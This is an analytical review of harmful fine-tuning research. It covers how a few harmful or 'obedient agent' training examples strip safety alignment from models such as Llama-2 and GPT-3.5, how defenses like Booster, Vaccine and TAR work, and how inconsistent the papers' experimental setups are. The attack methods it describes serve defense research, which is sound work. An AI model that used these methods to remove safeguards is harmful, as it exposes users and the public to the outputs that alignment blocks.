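# The standard experimental setup in harmful fine-tuning defense research, and what it can show

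## Harmful fine-tuning, defenses and datasets

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-aligned language model on data that includes harmful answers, after which the model complies with requests it used to refuse. It can happen through a fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and the provider trains and hosts the customized model. A customer can include harmful examples in the upload, deliberately or through carelessness. It can also happen with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain without supervision.

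Researchers have been publishing defenses against harmful fine-tuning since 2023. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, since updated) lists nearly forty. Many of the papers proposing these defenses run much the same experiment. They mix a small share of harmful examples into the data for a benign task, fine-tune the model on the mixture, and report how often it then answers harmfully and how well it does the task.

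### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first pretrains a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each next word or piece of a word well. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text. Because its training text contained harmful material, it will often continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one.

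Safety alignment is the training after pretraining that teaches a model to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, producing a chat model. *GradShield* (2026) describes the usual pipeline as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer.

SFT matters most here, because it is also the attacker's usual tool. Given prompts $u_i$ and wanted answers $a_i$, it looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the current weights $\theta$ that makes those answers as probable as possible:

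$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

This expression has the same form whatever the answers contain, so minimizing it is safety training if the $a_i$ are refusals of harmful requests and an attack if they are compliant answers to the same requests.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to reduce this. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to it, giving $W + AB^T$. The attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model use matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. If $A$ and $B$ each have 8 columns, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for each of these matrices instead of 16.8 million. This saving is useful both to fine-tuning services and to attackers with only one graphics card.

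### The 2023 result

In October 2023, several groups reported within days of each other that a little fine-tuning undoes safety alignment. The best-known report is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They attacked two chat models, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They trained for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, drawn from a collection that Anthropic had released. Each example included an instruction to always do what the user asks.

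The team gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate every response from 1 (harmless) to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 1.8% before the attack to 88.8% after training on ten examples and 91.8% after training on a hundred. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and 80.0% with a hundred. The ten-example attack took five gradient updates on Llama-2 and cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's checks on uploaded training data did not stop any of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

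Two further experiments suggested that filtering out harmful uploads would not be enough. In the first, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained no harmful content but trained the model to adopt the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". Fine-tuning on these raised the harmfulness rate to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 72.1% on Llama-2. In the second, they fine-tuned on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset. The rate still rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2. This effect was much smaller than that of the deliberate attacks, but it can affect customers who have no harmful intent.

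These models are no longer current, and the major providers have since begun to screen uploads for harmful content. Newer models are still vulnerable. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on ten harmless question-answer pairs greatly reduced refusals in both of the small instruction-tuned models it attacked. The attacker first trains the model to refuse the ten harmless questions, then trains it to answer them, and the training to answer generalizes to harmful questions.

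### Three moments to defend

Researchers sort defenses by when they act. An alignment-stage defense changes the model before any customer or attacker fine-tunes it. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the customer's training run, and a post-fine-tuning defense repairs the model afterwards. (The survey by Huang and colleagues now has a fourth heading, for developers who filter harmful text out of the pretraining data.)

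Only alignment-stage defenses can protect released weights, because someone who has downloaded the weights runs the fine-tuning themselves and has no reason to include a protective step or repair the model afterward. A provider does alignment once for all customers, but must repeat any extra work during or after fine-tuning for each job.

Three alignment-stage methods come up repeatedly in the disputes that follow. The survey supplies a shared notation for comparing their objectives. Let $f(w)$ be the loss of a model with weights $w$ on harmful questions paired with safe answers, and $h(w)$ its loss on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. A low loss means that the model assigns high probability to the paired answers.

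- Vaccine, by Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), trains the model to keep $f$ low while the training procedure disturbs its embeddings, the vectors that pass between its layers, in whatever direction hurts most within a fixed bound. The idea came from an observation that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts these embeddings, so a model already used to such shifts should lose less of its alignment.
- RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*, minimizes $f(w) - \lambda h(w) + \mu g(w)$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weightings and $g$ measures how far the embeddings of harmful text are from random noise. The aim is to leave an attacker little harmful knowledge to recover, even one who holds the weights, though its authors claim this only for attacks with data from the same distribution as the data used to build the defense.
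- TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulates fine-tuning attacks during its own training and adjusts the starting weights so that the model is still safe after the simulated attack. In simplified form it makes $h(w - \alpha\nabla h(w))$ large, where $w - \alpha\nabla h(w)$ is what the weights become after an attacker's training step of size $\alpha$. A second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

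The simplest defense during fine-tuning is to add safe examples to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues (2023) mixed a hundred refusals with the hundred harmful examples, which reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) refines the idea by alternating between steps on the provider's alignment data and steps on the customer's data. A penalty that grows with the squared distance from the weights at the last switch keeps each phase from moving the model far from where the other left it.

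Safe LoRA, by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), is applied after the customer has fine-tuned the model. It subtracts the weights of a base model from those of the matching chat model and treats the difference in each layer as the direction of alignment. Where the customer's LoRA update departs too much from that direction, Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection onto the direction. The method needs only the two sets of weights, with no data or further training. About 11% of the layers needed correction in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

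### The datasets

An experiment on harmful fine-tuning needs harmful questions with harmful answers for the attack, harmful questions to test the model afterwards, and a benign task to represent what the customer wanted. If the researchers align the model themselves, they also need harmful questions with safe answers. Datasets differ in which of these they can supply, and researchers are not always careful about the difference.

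BeaverTails, by Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), can supply all of the harmful material, both training answers and test prompts. Each item has a question, an answer and a label. The questions average about 14 words and ask for help with something such as a theft or an invasion of privacy. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, generated several answers to each question. Paid annotators checked every question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk under any of them. The full release has 333,963 labeled pairs, counting repeated annotations of the same pair, but only 99,734 distinct pairs, built on 16,851 distinct questions. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe". The annotators agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time, so some of the "harmful" answers are harmful only on one reading. A smaller release has 30,207 pairs on 7,774 questions.

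HEx-PHI contains only test prompts. Qi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with these 330 instructions, which were later named HEx-PHI. There are 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, including malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. Each item is a single request, such as a request for a persuasive but deceptive message, with no answer attached. For training, the same team used a separate set of 100 harmful examples with answers, which other papers call PureBad.

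AdvBench comes from research on attacks through prompts, where nobody retrains the model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes two parts, 500 short harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions. Harmful fine-tuning papers mostly use the instructions, as test prompts. Each instruction comes with only an opening line of the "Sure, here is" kind, which restates the request and stops before any content. The survey therefore somewhat overstates what AdvBench offers when it also lists it as a source of harmful answers. A researcher who wants full harmful answers to train on has to get them elsewhere.

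The three collections are not fully independent. BeaverTails took most of its questions from Anthropic's red-team data, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Qi and colleagues adapted many of the HEx-PHI prompts from the same conversations, and others from AdvBench. When a model is attacked with BeaverTails and tested on HEx-PHI, the test questions are therefore new, but often similar in type to those used in the attack.

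For the benign half of the mixture, four datasets recur. None of them is a source of harmful answers or harmful test prompts.

| Dataset | What an item looks like | Size | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence or phrase from a film review, to label positive or negative | About 67,000 training examples | Share of correct labels |
| AG News | The headline and opening of a news story, to sort into world, sports, business or science and technology | 120,000 training and 7,600 test items | Share of correct labels |
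| GSM8K | A school word problem, such as the change due after buying several loaves of bread, with a worked solution | About 8,500 problems | Share of correct final numbers |
| AlpacaEval | An open-ended request, such as drafting a polite email | 805 instructions | GPT-4 rates the answers |

### One attacker and the others

Every harmful fine-tuning experiment has to specify an attacker by the dataset, the number of harmful examples drawn from it, the number of passes over them, and the learning rate (the size of each training step). If harmful answers remain rare after this training, the defense has resisted that particular attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues objected in 2024 that earlier defenses, including Vaccine and RepNoise, had either been tested against few attackers or shown limited robustness. They tested their own defense, TAR, against up to 26 attackers.

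The attacker's learning rate can determine whether a defense appears to work. Rosati and colleagues applied Vaccine to Llama-2-7b-chat and then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28, against 0.47 for the undefended model. At $6 \times 10^{-5}$, with everything else unchanged, the scores were 0.70 and 0.73. This is weak evidence about Vaccine as it was intended to be used, because a rival team implemented it and applied it to a chat model that Meta had already aligned. But a reader who saw only the first pair of scores could not have predicted the second. The dispute over the standard experiment is about which other attackers a defense would resist, given that it resisted the one its developers chose.

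## The standard experiment, step by step

Booster is an alignment-stage defense from the same group as Vaccine and Lisa. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the test of this defense in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and later papers have copied many of the settings. More than a year later, *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) still used 1,000 user examples and the same learning rates, batch size and LoRA settings, on much newer models.

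The experiment imitates a fine-tuning service. The provider first aligns a base model, then fine-tunes it on one customer's upload, in which a share $p$ of the examples is harmful. The customer controls only the data, while the provider sets the learning rate and the number of passes. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest. They also assume that the provider has two datasets of its own, one pairing harmful questions with safe answers and the other pairing harmful questions with harmful answers. In slides for a talk on *Booster*, Huang (2025) specifies that the second dataset has the same distribution as the attacker's harmful data but contains different examples.

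### Stage one: aligning the model

Because the team starts with the base version of Llama-2-7B, not the chat version, the team does the safety training itself. It uses 5,000 harmful questions with safe answers from an enriched version of BeaverTails that Rosati and colleagues released. Each pair goes into a fixed template with slots for an instruction, an input and a response, and the customer's data and the test prompts later go into the same template.

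The team trains with LoRA at rank 32, so the two thin matrices have 32 columns each. LoRA's alpha setting is 4. The usual implementation multiplies the added matrix by alpha over rank, here one eighth. The optimizer is AdamW, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. AdamW adapts the size of each weight's step to its recent gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly during training.

Training uses batches of ten pairs and updates the weights once per batch, so one pass over 5,000 pairs takes 500 optimizer steps and twenty passes take 10,000.

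For the SFT baseline, that is all of stage one. Over the 10,000 steps, its average loss on the safe answers fell from 1.284 to 0.013, which means the probability it gave each successive piece of a safe answer rose from about 28% to about 99%. After this training, a model answers very few harmful requests. When the team aligned another base model, Gemma-2-9B, with plain SFT and tested it before any customer fine-tuned it, 1.5% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful.

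### What Booster adds

The idea for Booster came from comparing two fine-tuning runs on an aligned Llama-2-7B, one using only SST-2 film reviews and the other only harmful examples. Training on reviews hardly changed the harmful score and slightly raised the model's loss on harmful answers. Training on harmful examples lowered that loss sharply, even on examples the model had never seen. Huang and colleagues call a single training step on harmful data a "harmful perturbation", and designed Booster to reduce how much each such step lowers the loss on harmful answers.

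During alignment, Booster minimizes

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ and $h$ are again the losses on safe and on harmful answers. The baseline minimizes $f$ alone, and only Booster uses $h$, which it measures on 5,000 harmful question-answer pairs. The gradient $\nabla h(w)$ points in the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights the way an attacker's training step would. Dividing by its length $\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$ means the simulated step is always $\alpha$ long. The bracket is therefore the drop in harmful loss from one simulated attack step, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that drop is penalized. By default $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 5. If the harmful loss fell from 1.70 to 1.62 in the simulated step, the bracket would be 0.08 and the penalty 0.40.

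A first-order approximation makes the aim easier to see. For a small $\alpha$,

$$h\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right) \approx h(w) - \alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$$

so the bracket is roughly $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$. Booster is, approximately, a penalty on the steepness of the harmful loss, and it steers training toward weights around which that loss is nearly flat. An attacker who starts from such a place gains little from the first step. The formula looks only one short step ahead, though, while the attack in this experiment takes 2,000 steps. Whether the ground stays flat for that long is something only an experiment can settle.

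Booster aims to limit how much the simulated attack lowers the harmful loss, whereas TAR aims to make that loss high after the attack. The Booster paper first tried a term like TAR's, but training became unstable, the harmful loss exploded, and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

Minimizing the objective exactly would require second derivatives of $h$, which are very expensive to compute for a model this size. The team treats the factor that contains them as constant, which leaves this update with learning rate $\eta$:

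$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[\nabla f(w_t) + \lambda\left(\nabla h(w_t) - \nabla h\left(w_t - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w_t)}{\lVert\nabla h(w_t)\rVert}\right)\right)\right]$$

Each optimizer step in Booster takes three gradient computations. The first is for $f$ on a batch of safe answers, the second is for $h$ on a batch of harmful ones, and the third is for $h$ on the same harmful batch after the simulated step. Alignment with Booster took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 hours for the baseline.

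Taken alone, the $\nabla h(w_t)$ term trains the model to give harmful answers. The next term raises the harmful loss at the point the simulated attack has reached. Where the gradient is the same at both points, the two terms cancel, and nothing in the objective rewards a high harmful loss in itself. This matches the training log, where the baseline's harmful loss rose from 1.582 to 3.920 over the 10,000 alignment steps, while Booster's rose only to 1.736.

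After alignment, the Booster model predicts harmful answers almost as well as the base model did before alignment, although it has learned the safe answers about as well as the baseline has. Both can be true because $h$ measures how well the model predicts each word of a harmful answer given the harmful words before it, which can be easy even for a model that would never begin such an answer. Huang and colleagues call the low starting loss "a strange phenomenon" and can only conjecture that it arises because the added term changes how learning safe answers carries over to harmful ones. Since the Booster model starts with a much lower harmful loss than the baseline, its protection has to come from how slowly that loss falls under attack.

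### Stage two: the customer's upload

The default upload has $n = 1{,}000$ examples with $p = 0.1$, so it contains 900 SST-2 reviews and 100 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, none of them among the 5,000 that the defense used. Each review comes with an instruction to reply only "positive" or "negative".

The provider fine-tunes the aligned model on this mixture with ordinary SFT, for both the baseline and Booster. The LoRA settings, optimizer and batch size are the same as in stage one, but the learning rate drops to $1 \times 10^{-5}$, a fiftieth of its earlier value. Training again makes 20 passes over the data.

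The size of the attack follows from these numbers:

- One pass over 1,000 examples in batches of ten takes 100 optimizer steps, so 20 passes take 2,000.
- An average batch has one harmful example and nine reviews. If the order is random, about 35% of batches have no harmful example at all.
- The model meets each of the 100 harmful examples 20 times, which makes 2,000 harmful presentations out of 20,000.

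The harmful ratio is measured in examples, not words. The correct answer to a review is one word long, while the answers that Ji and colleagues collected for the smaller BeaverTails release average 61 words. An average batch therefore has about 70 answer words, and close to nine tenths of them are in the harmful example. How much this strengthens the attack depends on whether the training code averages the loss over words or over examples. Either way, "10% harmful" may understate how much of what the model learns from is harmful.

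In their survey, Huang and colleagues explain that they use a low learning rate, $1 \times 10^{-5}$, because they found that the model still learns the customer's task well and the harmful score does not rise very much. They argue that a commercial provider would prefer a rate with both properties. This is reasonable, but the low rate also makes the setting somewhat protective before any defense is applied. They chose 20 passes because the fine-tuning loss is almost zero by then.

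Stage two takes about six minutes on the team's hardware. This speed is part of the experiment's appeal because a small university group can repeat it dozens of times with different mixtures.

### Scoring

The team then tests the fine-tuned model on two sets of items. The first is 1,000 harmful prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails, which the model has not seen. A moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained on their own labels classifies each prompt and its answer, as a pair, as harmful or safe. Judged alone, almost every prompt would look harmful. A pair counts as safe if the answer refuses or steers the person away from the harm. The harmful score is the percentage of the 1,000 answers that the moderation model marks as harmful, so each answer is worth 0.1 percentage points.

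One example prompt in the paper is a question about how deep to bury a body so that a cadaver dog will not find it. The Booster model declined to answer. The models trained with SFT, Lisa, RepNoise and Vaccine all answered, and the moderation model marked all four answers as harmful. One of the four was garbled advice on how deep a Labrador would need to be buried, but it counts as much as a competent answer would have.

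The second set is 872 labeled sentences from SST-2. Fine-tune accuracy is the percentage that the model labels correctly. Researchers measure it to detect defenses that keep the model safe by preventing it from learning anything, and so would be useless to a customer.

### The harmful-ratio table

The paper's first results table reports runs of stage two with different shares of harmful data. The total stays at 1,000 examples, so each added harmful example replaces a review, and the number of optimizer steps does not change.

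| | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.15$ | $p = 0.2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | |
| **Harmful score** | | | | | | |
| SFT baseline | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 33.58 |
| Lisa | 0.9 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 39.1 | 21.88 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 | 31.02 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 | 28.20 |
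| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 10.94 |
| **Fine-tune accuracy** | | | | | | |
| SFT baseline | 81.54 | 91.74 | 93.12 | 92.66 | 92.89 | 90.39 |
| Booster | 92.89 | 92.32 | 93.23 | 93.35 | 93.35 | 93.03 |

Each column compares defenses against the same attack. At the default of $p = 0.1$, the baseline model gave harmful answers to 337 of the 1,000 prompts and the Booster model to 83. Each row shows how one defense holds up as $p$ increases. The $p = 0$ column is a control, where training for 2,000 steps on film reviews alone leaves every model's refusals almost intact, so the increase in harmful answers at higher $p$ comes from the harmful examples.

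Huang and colleagues base their main claim on the last column. They report that Booster's harmful score is on average 22.64 percentage points lower than the baseline's, and its fine-tune accuracy 2.64 points higher. In relative terms, the average harmful score is about two thirds lower.

The claim about harmful scores is well supported for this attack. The gap between 33.7 and 8.3 is 25.4 points, while the sampling error with 1,000 test prompts is about ±3 points on the higher score and under ±2 on the lower. Randomness in training adds further error. The table gives single figures without error bars, and elsewhere the paper reports 4.0 for Booster at what appear to be the same default settings. A shift of a few points would still leave Booster far ahead in every column with harmful data. The paper also describes Booster as consistently better at all harmful ratios, which is slightly too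 strong, because at $p = 0$ its harmful score is the highest of the five, though only 0.6 points above the baseline. Entesari and Fazlyab improve on the Booster paper by running each fine-tuning job with three random seeds and reporting the spread.

The average makes the accuracy claim look stronger than it is. Nearly all of the 2.64 points come from the $p = 0$ column, where the baseline scores only 81.54%. Over the other four columns, Booster's lead averages less than half a point. At $p = 0.1$ it is 0.11 points, or one of the 872 test sentences. A fair conclusion from these four columns is that Booster does the customer's task no worse than an undefended model.

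Huang and colleagues suspect that the figure of 81.54% is low because plain SFT overfits the safe answers, so the model learns to refuse even harmless questions. The next column fits this explanation. Replacing 50 reviews with 50 harmful examples raised the baseline's accuracy on reviews by ten points, which would be odd unless the harmful examples also made the model less likely to refuse.

### How the score rises with $p$

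Booster's score rises steadily, from 1.9 with no harmful examples to 25.5 with 200. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a common weakness of alignment-stage defenses. Their table also shows it in Lisa, which acts during fine-tuning and rises from 0.9 to 39.1.

As $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, Booster's lead over the baseline widens from 17.1 points to 36.2, but the share of the baseline's harmful answers that it removes falls from 78% to 59%. Between 100 and 200 harmful examples, Booster's harmful score triples, while the baseline's nearly doubles. A provider using Booster ends up slightly worse off with 200 harmful examples in the upload than a provider with no defense does with 50. Booster's score is still rising at 200, where the table stops, and a larger upload with the same harmful ratio also raises it.

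The team also tracked the default attack step by step. The baseline's harmful score climbed throughout and still seemed to be rising when training stopped at 2,000 steps, while Booster's hardly changed. The losses followed the pattern the objective is designed to produce. Booster's harmful loss started low and fell slowly, while the baseline's started high but fell fast enough to end well below Booster's.

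### Other tasks and models

The size of the effect varies considerably with the benign task. With AG News in place of SST-2, Booster reduced the harmful score from 30.7 to 7.1. With GSM8K, it reduced the score from 23.2 to 9.5, about the same as Lisa's 10.0. (Another table in the paper lists 14.8 and 6.4 for GSM8K. Its baseline figures are identical to those for $p = 0.05$, so it probably reports the weaker attack.) With AlpacaEval, Booster reduced the score only from 40.7 to 36.7, while Lisa's score was 14.3. The AlpacaEval run was also longer, because the team trained on its 700 examples for 100 passes, or 7,000 optimizer steps instead of 2,000.

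The undefended baseline varies just as much between models. After the same SST-2 attack, its harmful score was 25.5 on Qwen2-7B, 33.7 on Llama-2-7B and 64.3 on Gemma-2-9B. Booster reduced these scores to 1.6, 8.3 and 11.2. A harmful score therefore means little without its baseline, and baselines from different papers are hard to compare even when most settings match. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,000 examples, the 10% harmful share, the learning rate and the 20 passes, but used Llama-3.1-8B, a batch size of 32 and different LoRA settings. Its SFT baseline scored 67.8 on SST-2, and Booster scored 59.8.

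## How much of the setup papers really share

Many papers have copied *Booster*'s settings, but the field has no single agreed experiment. The survey by Huang and colleagues classifies 31 defenses, three of them for image or vision-language models, by the fine-tuning data their developers used to attack them. By its labels, ten papers used only harmless data, eleven used only data with harmful examples, and ten used both. Huang and colleagues don't say which kind of defense works best against which kind of attack, because many papers test only one kind of attack, and those that test the same kind take their examples from different datasets.

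### Two lines of work

The survey's lists of datasets, metrics and models point to two lines of work. One comes from Huang's own group and includes Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and Antidote, a defense that sets harmful weights to zero after fine-tuning. In these papers, the group aligns a base model itself and relies on BeaverTails and its moderation model, as in the *Booster* experiment.

The other line, which includes Safe LoRA, follows Qi and colleagues (2023). Its papers start from a chat model, most often Llama-2-7b-Chat, so they need no alignment data. Some attack with harmful examples alone, without a benign task. The test prompts usually come from HEx-PHI or AdvBench. To score the answers, researchers either ask GPT-4 to rate them from 1 to 5 or search them for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", counting any answer without one as a successful attack.

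The division between the two lines is loose, and some papers combine features of both. RepNoise starts from a chat model but uses a classifier to score answers. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) also starts from Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tunes it on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K and reports the same two metrics as *Booster*. *Panacea* (2025) mostly uses base models but repeats one comparison on three chat models.

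According to the survey, the terms "harmfulness score", "attack success rate" and "harmful score" all refer to roughly the same property, though researchers measure it in different ways. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also found that metrics and notation differ widely between studies, and had to match equivalent names before organizing them.

### Counting the combinations

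Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, tried to measure how fragmented the setups are. They recorded the datasets used by each of 24 defenses published within about a year. More than 60% of the defenses (at least 15) used a combination of datasets that no other defense in the group used.

This figure can understate how much of the setup papers share, because it counts only exact combinations of datasets. Two papers that share SST-2, AG News and GSM8K but differ in a fourth dataset count as different, although a reader could still compare them on the first three. The figure can also overstate how much papers share, because two papers with identical datasets can differ in model, learning rate, harmful ratio and scorer.

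The same team built a toolkit to standardize the protocol, with Llama-2-7B-chat as the model and 5% or 30% harmful data. It caps the SST-2, AG News and GSM8K training sets at 5,000 examples and cites *Booster* as one of the papers that used the same cap. But *Booster*'s default is 1,000, so the toolkit misreports a basic setting of the experiment it was meant to standardize.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, an expanded version of that project, chart what the developers of four alignment-stage defenses measured. Two of these are TAR and Vaccine. The others are Representation Routing, which disrupts the internal processing behind harmful answers, and LAT, which trains the model while an adversary disturbs its internal representations. The chart has three columns for safety:

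- BeaverTails, which only Vaccine's developers used.
- StrongREJECT, a rating from 0 to 1 of how fully and usefully an answer serves a harmful request, which only LAT's developers used.
- A GPT-4 judge, which again only LAT's developers used.

TAR and Representation Routing have no mark in any of the three, though both had other kinds of safety tests (TAR faced up to 26 attackers). Four chosen examples cannot show how common the problem is, and they are not independent support for the 60% figure because they come from the same project. They do show that a reader could not have ranked the defenses by safety from the four papers.

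### Recent papers side by side

The base-model line looks much more uniform, so it is the best place to check whether shared settings produce comparable numbers. Besides *Panacea* and *Safety Anchor*, three recent papers describe their experiments in enough detail:

- *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) finds out which safe answers a model forgets most easily during fine-tuning and gives them more attention during alignment.
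- Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, learn a weight for each example in the customer's upload, so that examples at odds with the provider's safety data count for little.
- Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine a penalty much like Booster's with lower weights, during fine-tuning, for examples that the aligned model would rather refuse.

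*Panacea* itself adds a change to the weights after fine-tuning, chosen to raise the loss on harmful answers.

All six papers in the table take their harmful examples from BeaverTails, use 1,000 training examples by default, test on BeaverTails prompts and score with the moderation model. The last column is the harmful score of the undefended SFT baseline when 10% of the data is harmful and the benign task is GSM8K, except in the last row.

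| Paper | Starting model | Default $p$ | Passes | Learning rate | Optimizer steps | Test prompts | Undefended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Booster* | Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 20 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2,000 | 1,000 | 23.2 |
| *Panacea* | Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 20 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2,000 | 1,000 | 45.8 |
| *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* | Llama 7B | 0.1 | 5 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 625 | 1,000 | 41.6 |
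| Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 20 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2,000 | 1,000 | 14.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 20 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 1,250 | 699 | 15.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 20 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 630 | 1,000 | 67.8 (SST-2) |

The undefended score is measured without any defense, so it should be roughly the same across the first five rows if the experiment were standard. Instead, it ranges from 14.8 to 45.8.

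The lowest figure is doubtful. Hu and colleagues list 14.8 for an attack with 10% harmful data, but it matches the second GSM8K figure in the *Booster* paper, which probably belongs to the 5% attack. Without the 14.8, the scores still differ by a factor of three. Their SST-2 table also matches *Booster*'s exactly for the baseline and all four rival defenses at all five harmful ratios. Reusing published numbers is reasonable when the setup is the same, and they say they follow the earlier setup for fair comparison. But if the numbers were reused, the agreement between the two papers is not evidence that the result replicates.

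*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* describes a test with 1,000 prompts, but its score of 41.63% cannot come from a single run on 1,000 answers. The score matches 209 harmful answers out of 502, and most of the paper's other harmful scores also match a whole number of answers out of 502. The team probably scored about half as many answers as the paper describes.

The learning rate probably explains much of the spread. *Panacea* matches *Booster* in model, number of examples, batch size, epochs and LoRA settings, but doubles the attack's learning rate. Its undefended score is 45.8 on GSM8K and 55.5 on SST-2, compared with 23.2 and 33.7 in *Booster*. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), raising the learning rate from $1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, with LoRA at rank 32, increased the SFT baseline's average attack success rate from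 1.3% to 67.5%.

Results can differ between papers even at the same learning rate. With 20% harmful data mixed into SST-2, the undefended Llama-2-7B scored 61.7 in the *Booster* paper and 36.3 in the one by Nguyen and colleagues. Both teams used 1,000 examples, 20 passes and a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 16 instead of 10, raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, rebuilt the data splits to keep them separate, and tested on a different set of BeaverTails prompts. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gap, and their effects can't be separated using the two papers alone.

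The papers that agree on settings have overlapping authors, so they did not arrive at those settings independently. Tiansheng Huang, the first author of *Booster*, is also an author of *Panacea*, and the name Li Shen appears on *Panacea*, *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* and the paper by Hu and colleagues. The settings have also spread further. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) still fine-tunes Llama-2-7B by default, with 1,000 GSM8K examples and a harmful ratio of 0.2, and scores it on the same two metrics.

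One sign of improvement is that some papers repeat their runs. Entesari and Fazlyab use three random seeds, and so do Nguyen and colleagues, except on AlpacaEval, where Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment once to save on GPT-4 fees. But the main tables in *Panacea*, *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* and Hu and colleagues' paper give one number per cell, with no indication of how much it varies between runs.

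### Other tests under similar names

The test varies more outside these six papers. *SLDR* (2026) keeps the 20 passes, the learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and the batches of ten, but scores answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) trains all the weights of three chat models and embeds some of the harmful material in ordinary training examples. *DataShield* (2026) looks for risky examples in fine-tuning data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) trains for one pass on 6,000 BeaverTails examples, with no benign task mixed in.

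| Paper | Harmful test prompts | Measure of harm | Measure of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLDR* | BeaverTails, DirectHarm4, HarmBench, HEx-PHI | Share that Llama Guard 3 calls unsafe | Accuracy on the customer's task |
| *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* | HEx-PHI, BeaverTails | Attack success rate | Scores on GSM8K and on dialogue summaries |
| *DataShield* | HEx-PHI, HarmBench | Attack success rate | General instructions, coding and GSM8K |
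| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* | AdvBench, BeaverTails, HEx-PHI | Attack success rate | GSM8K accuracy |
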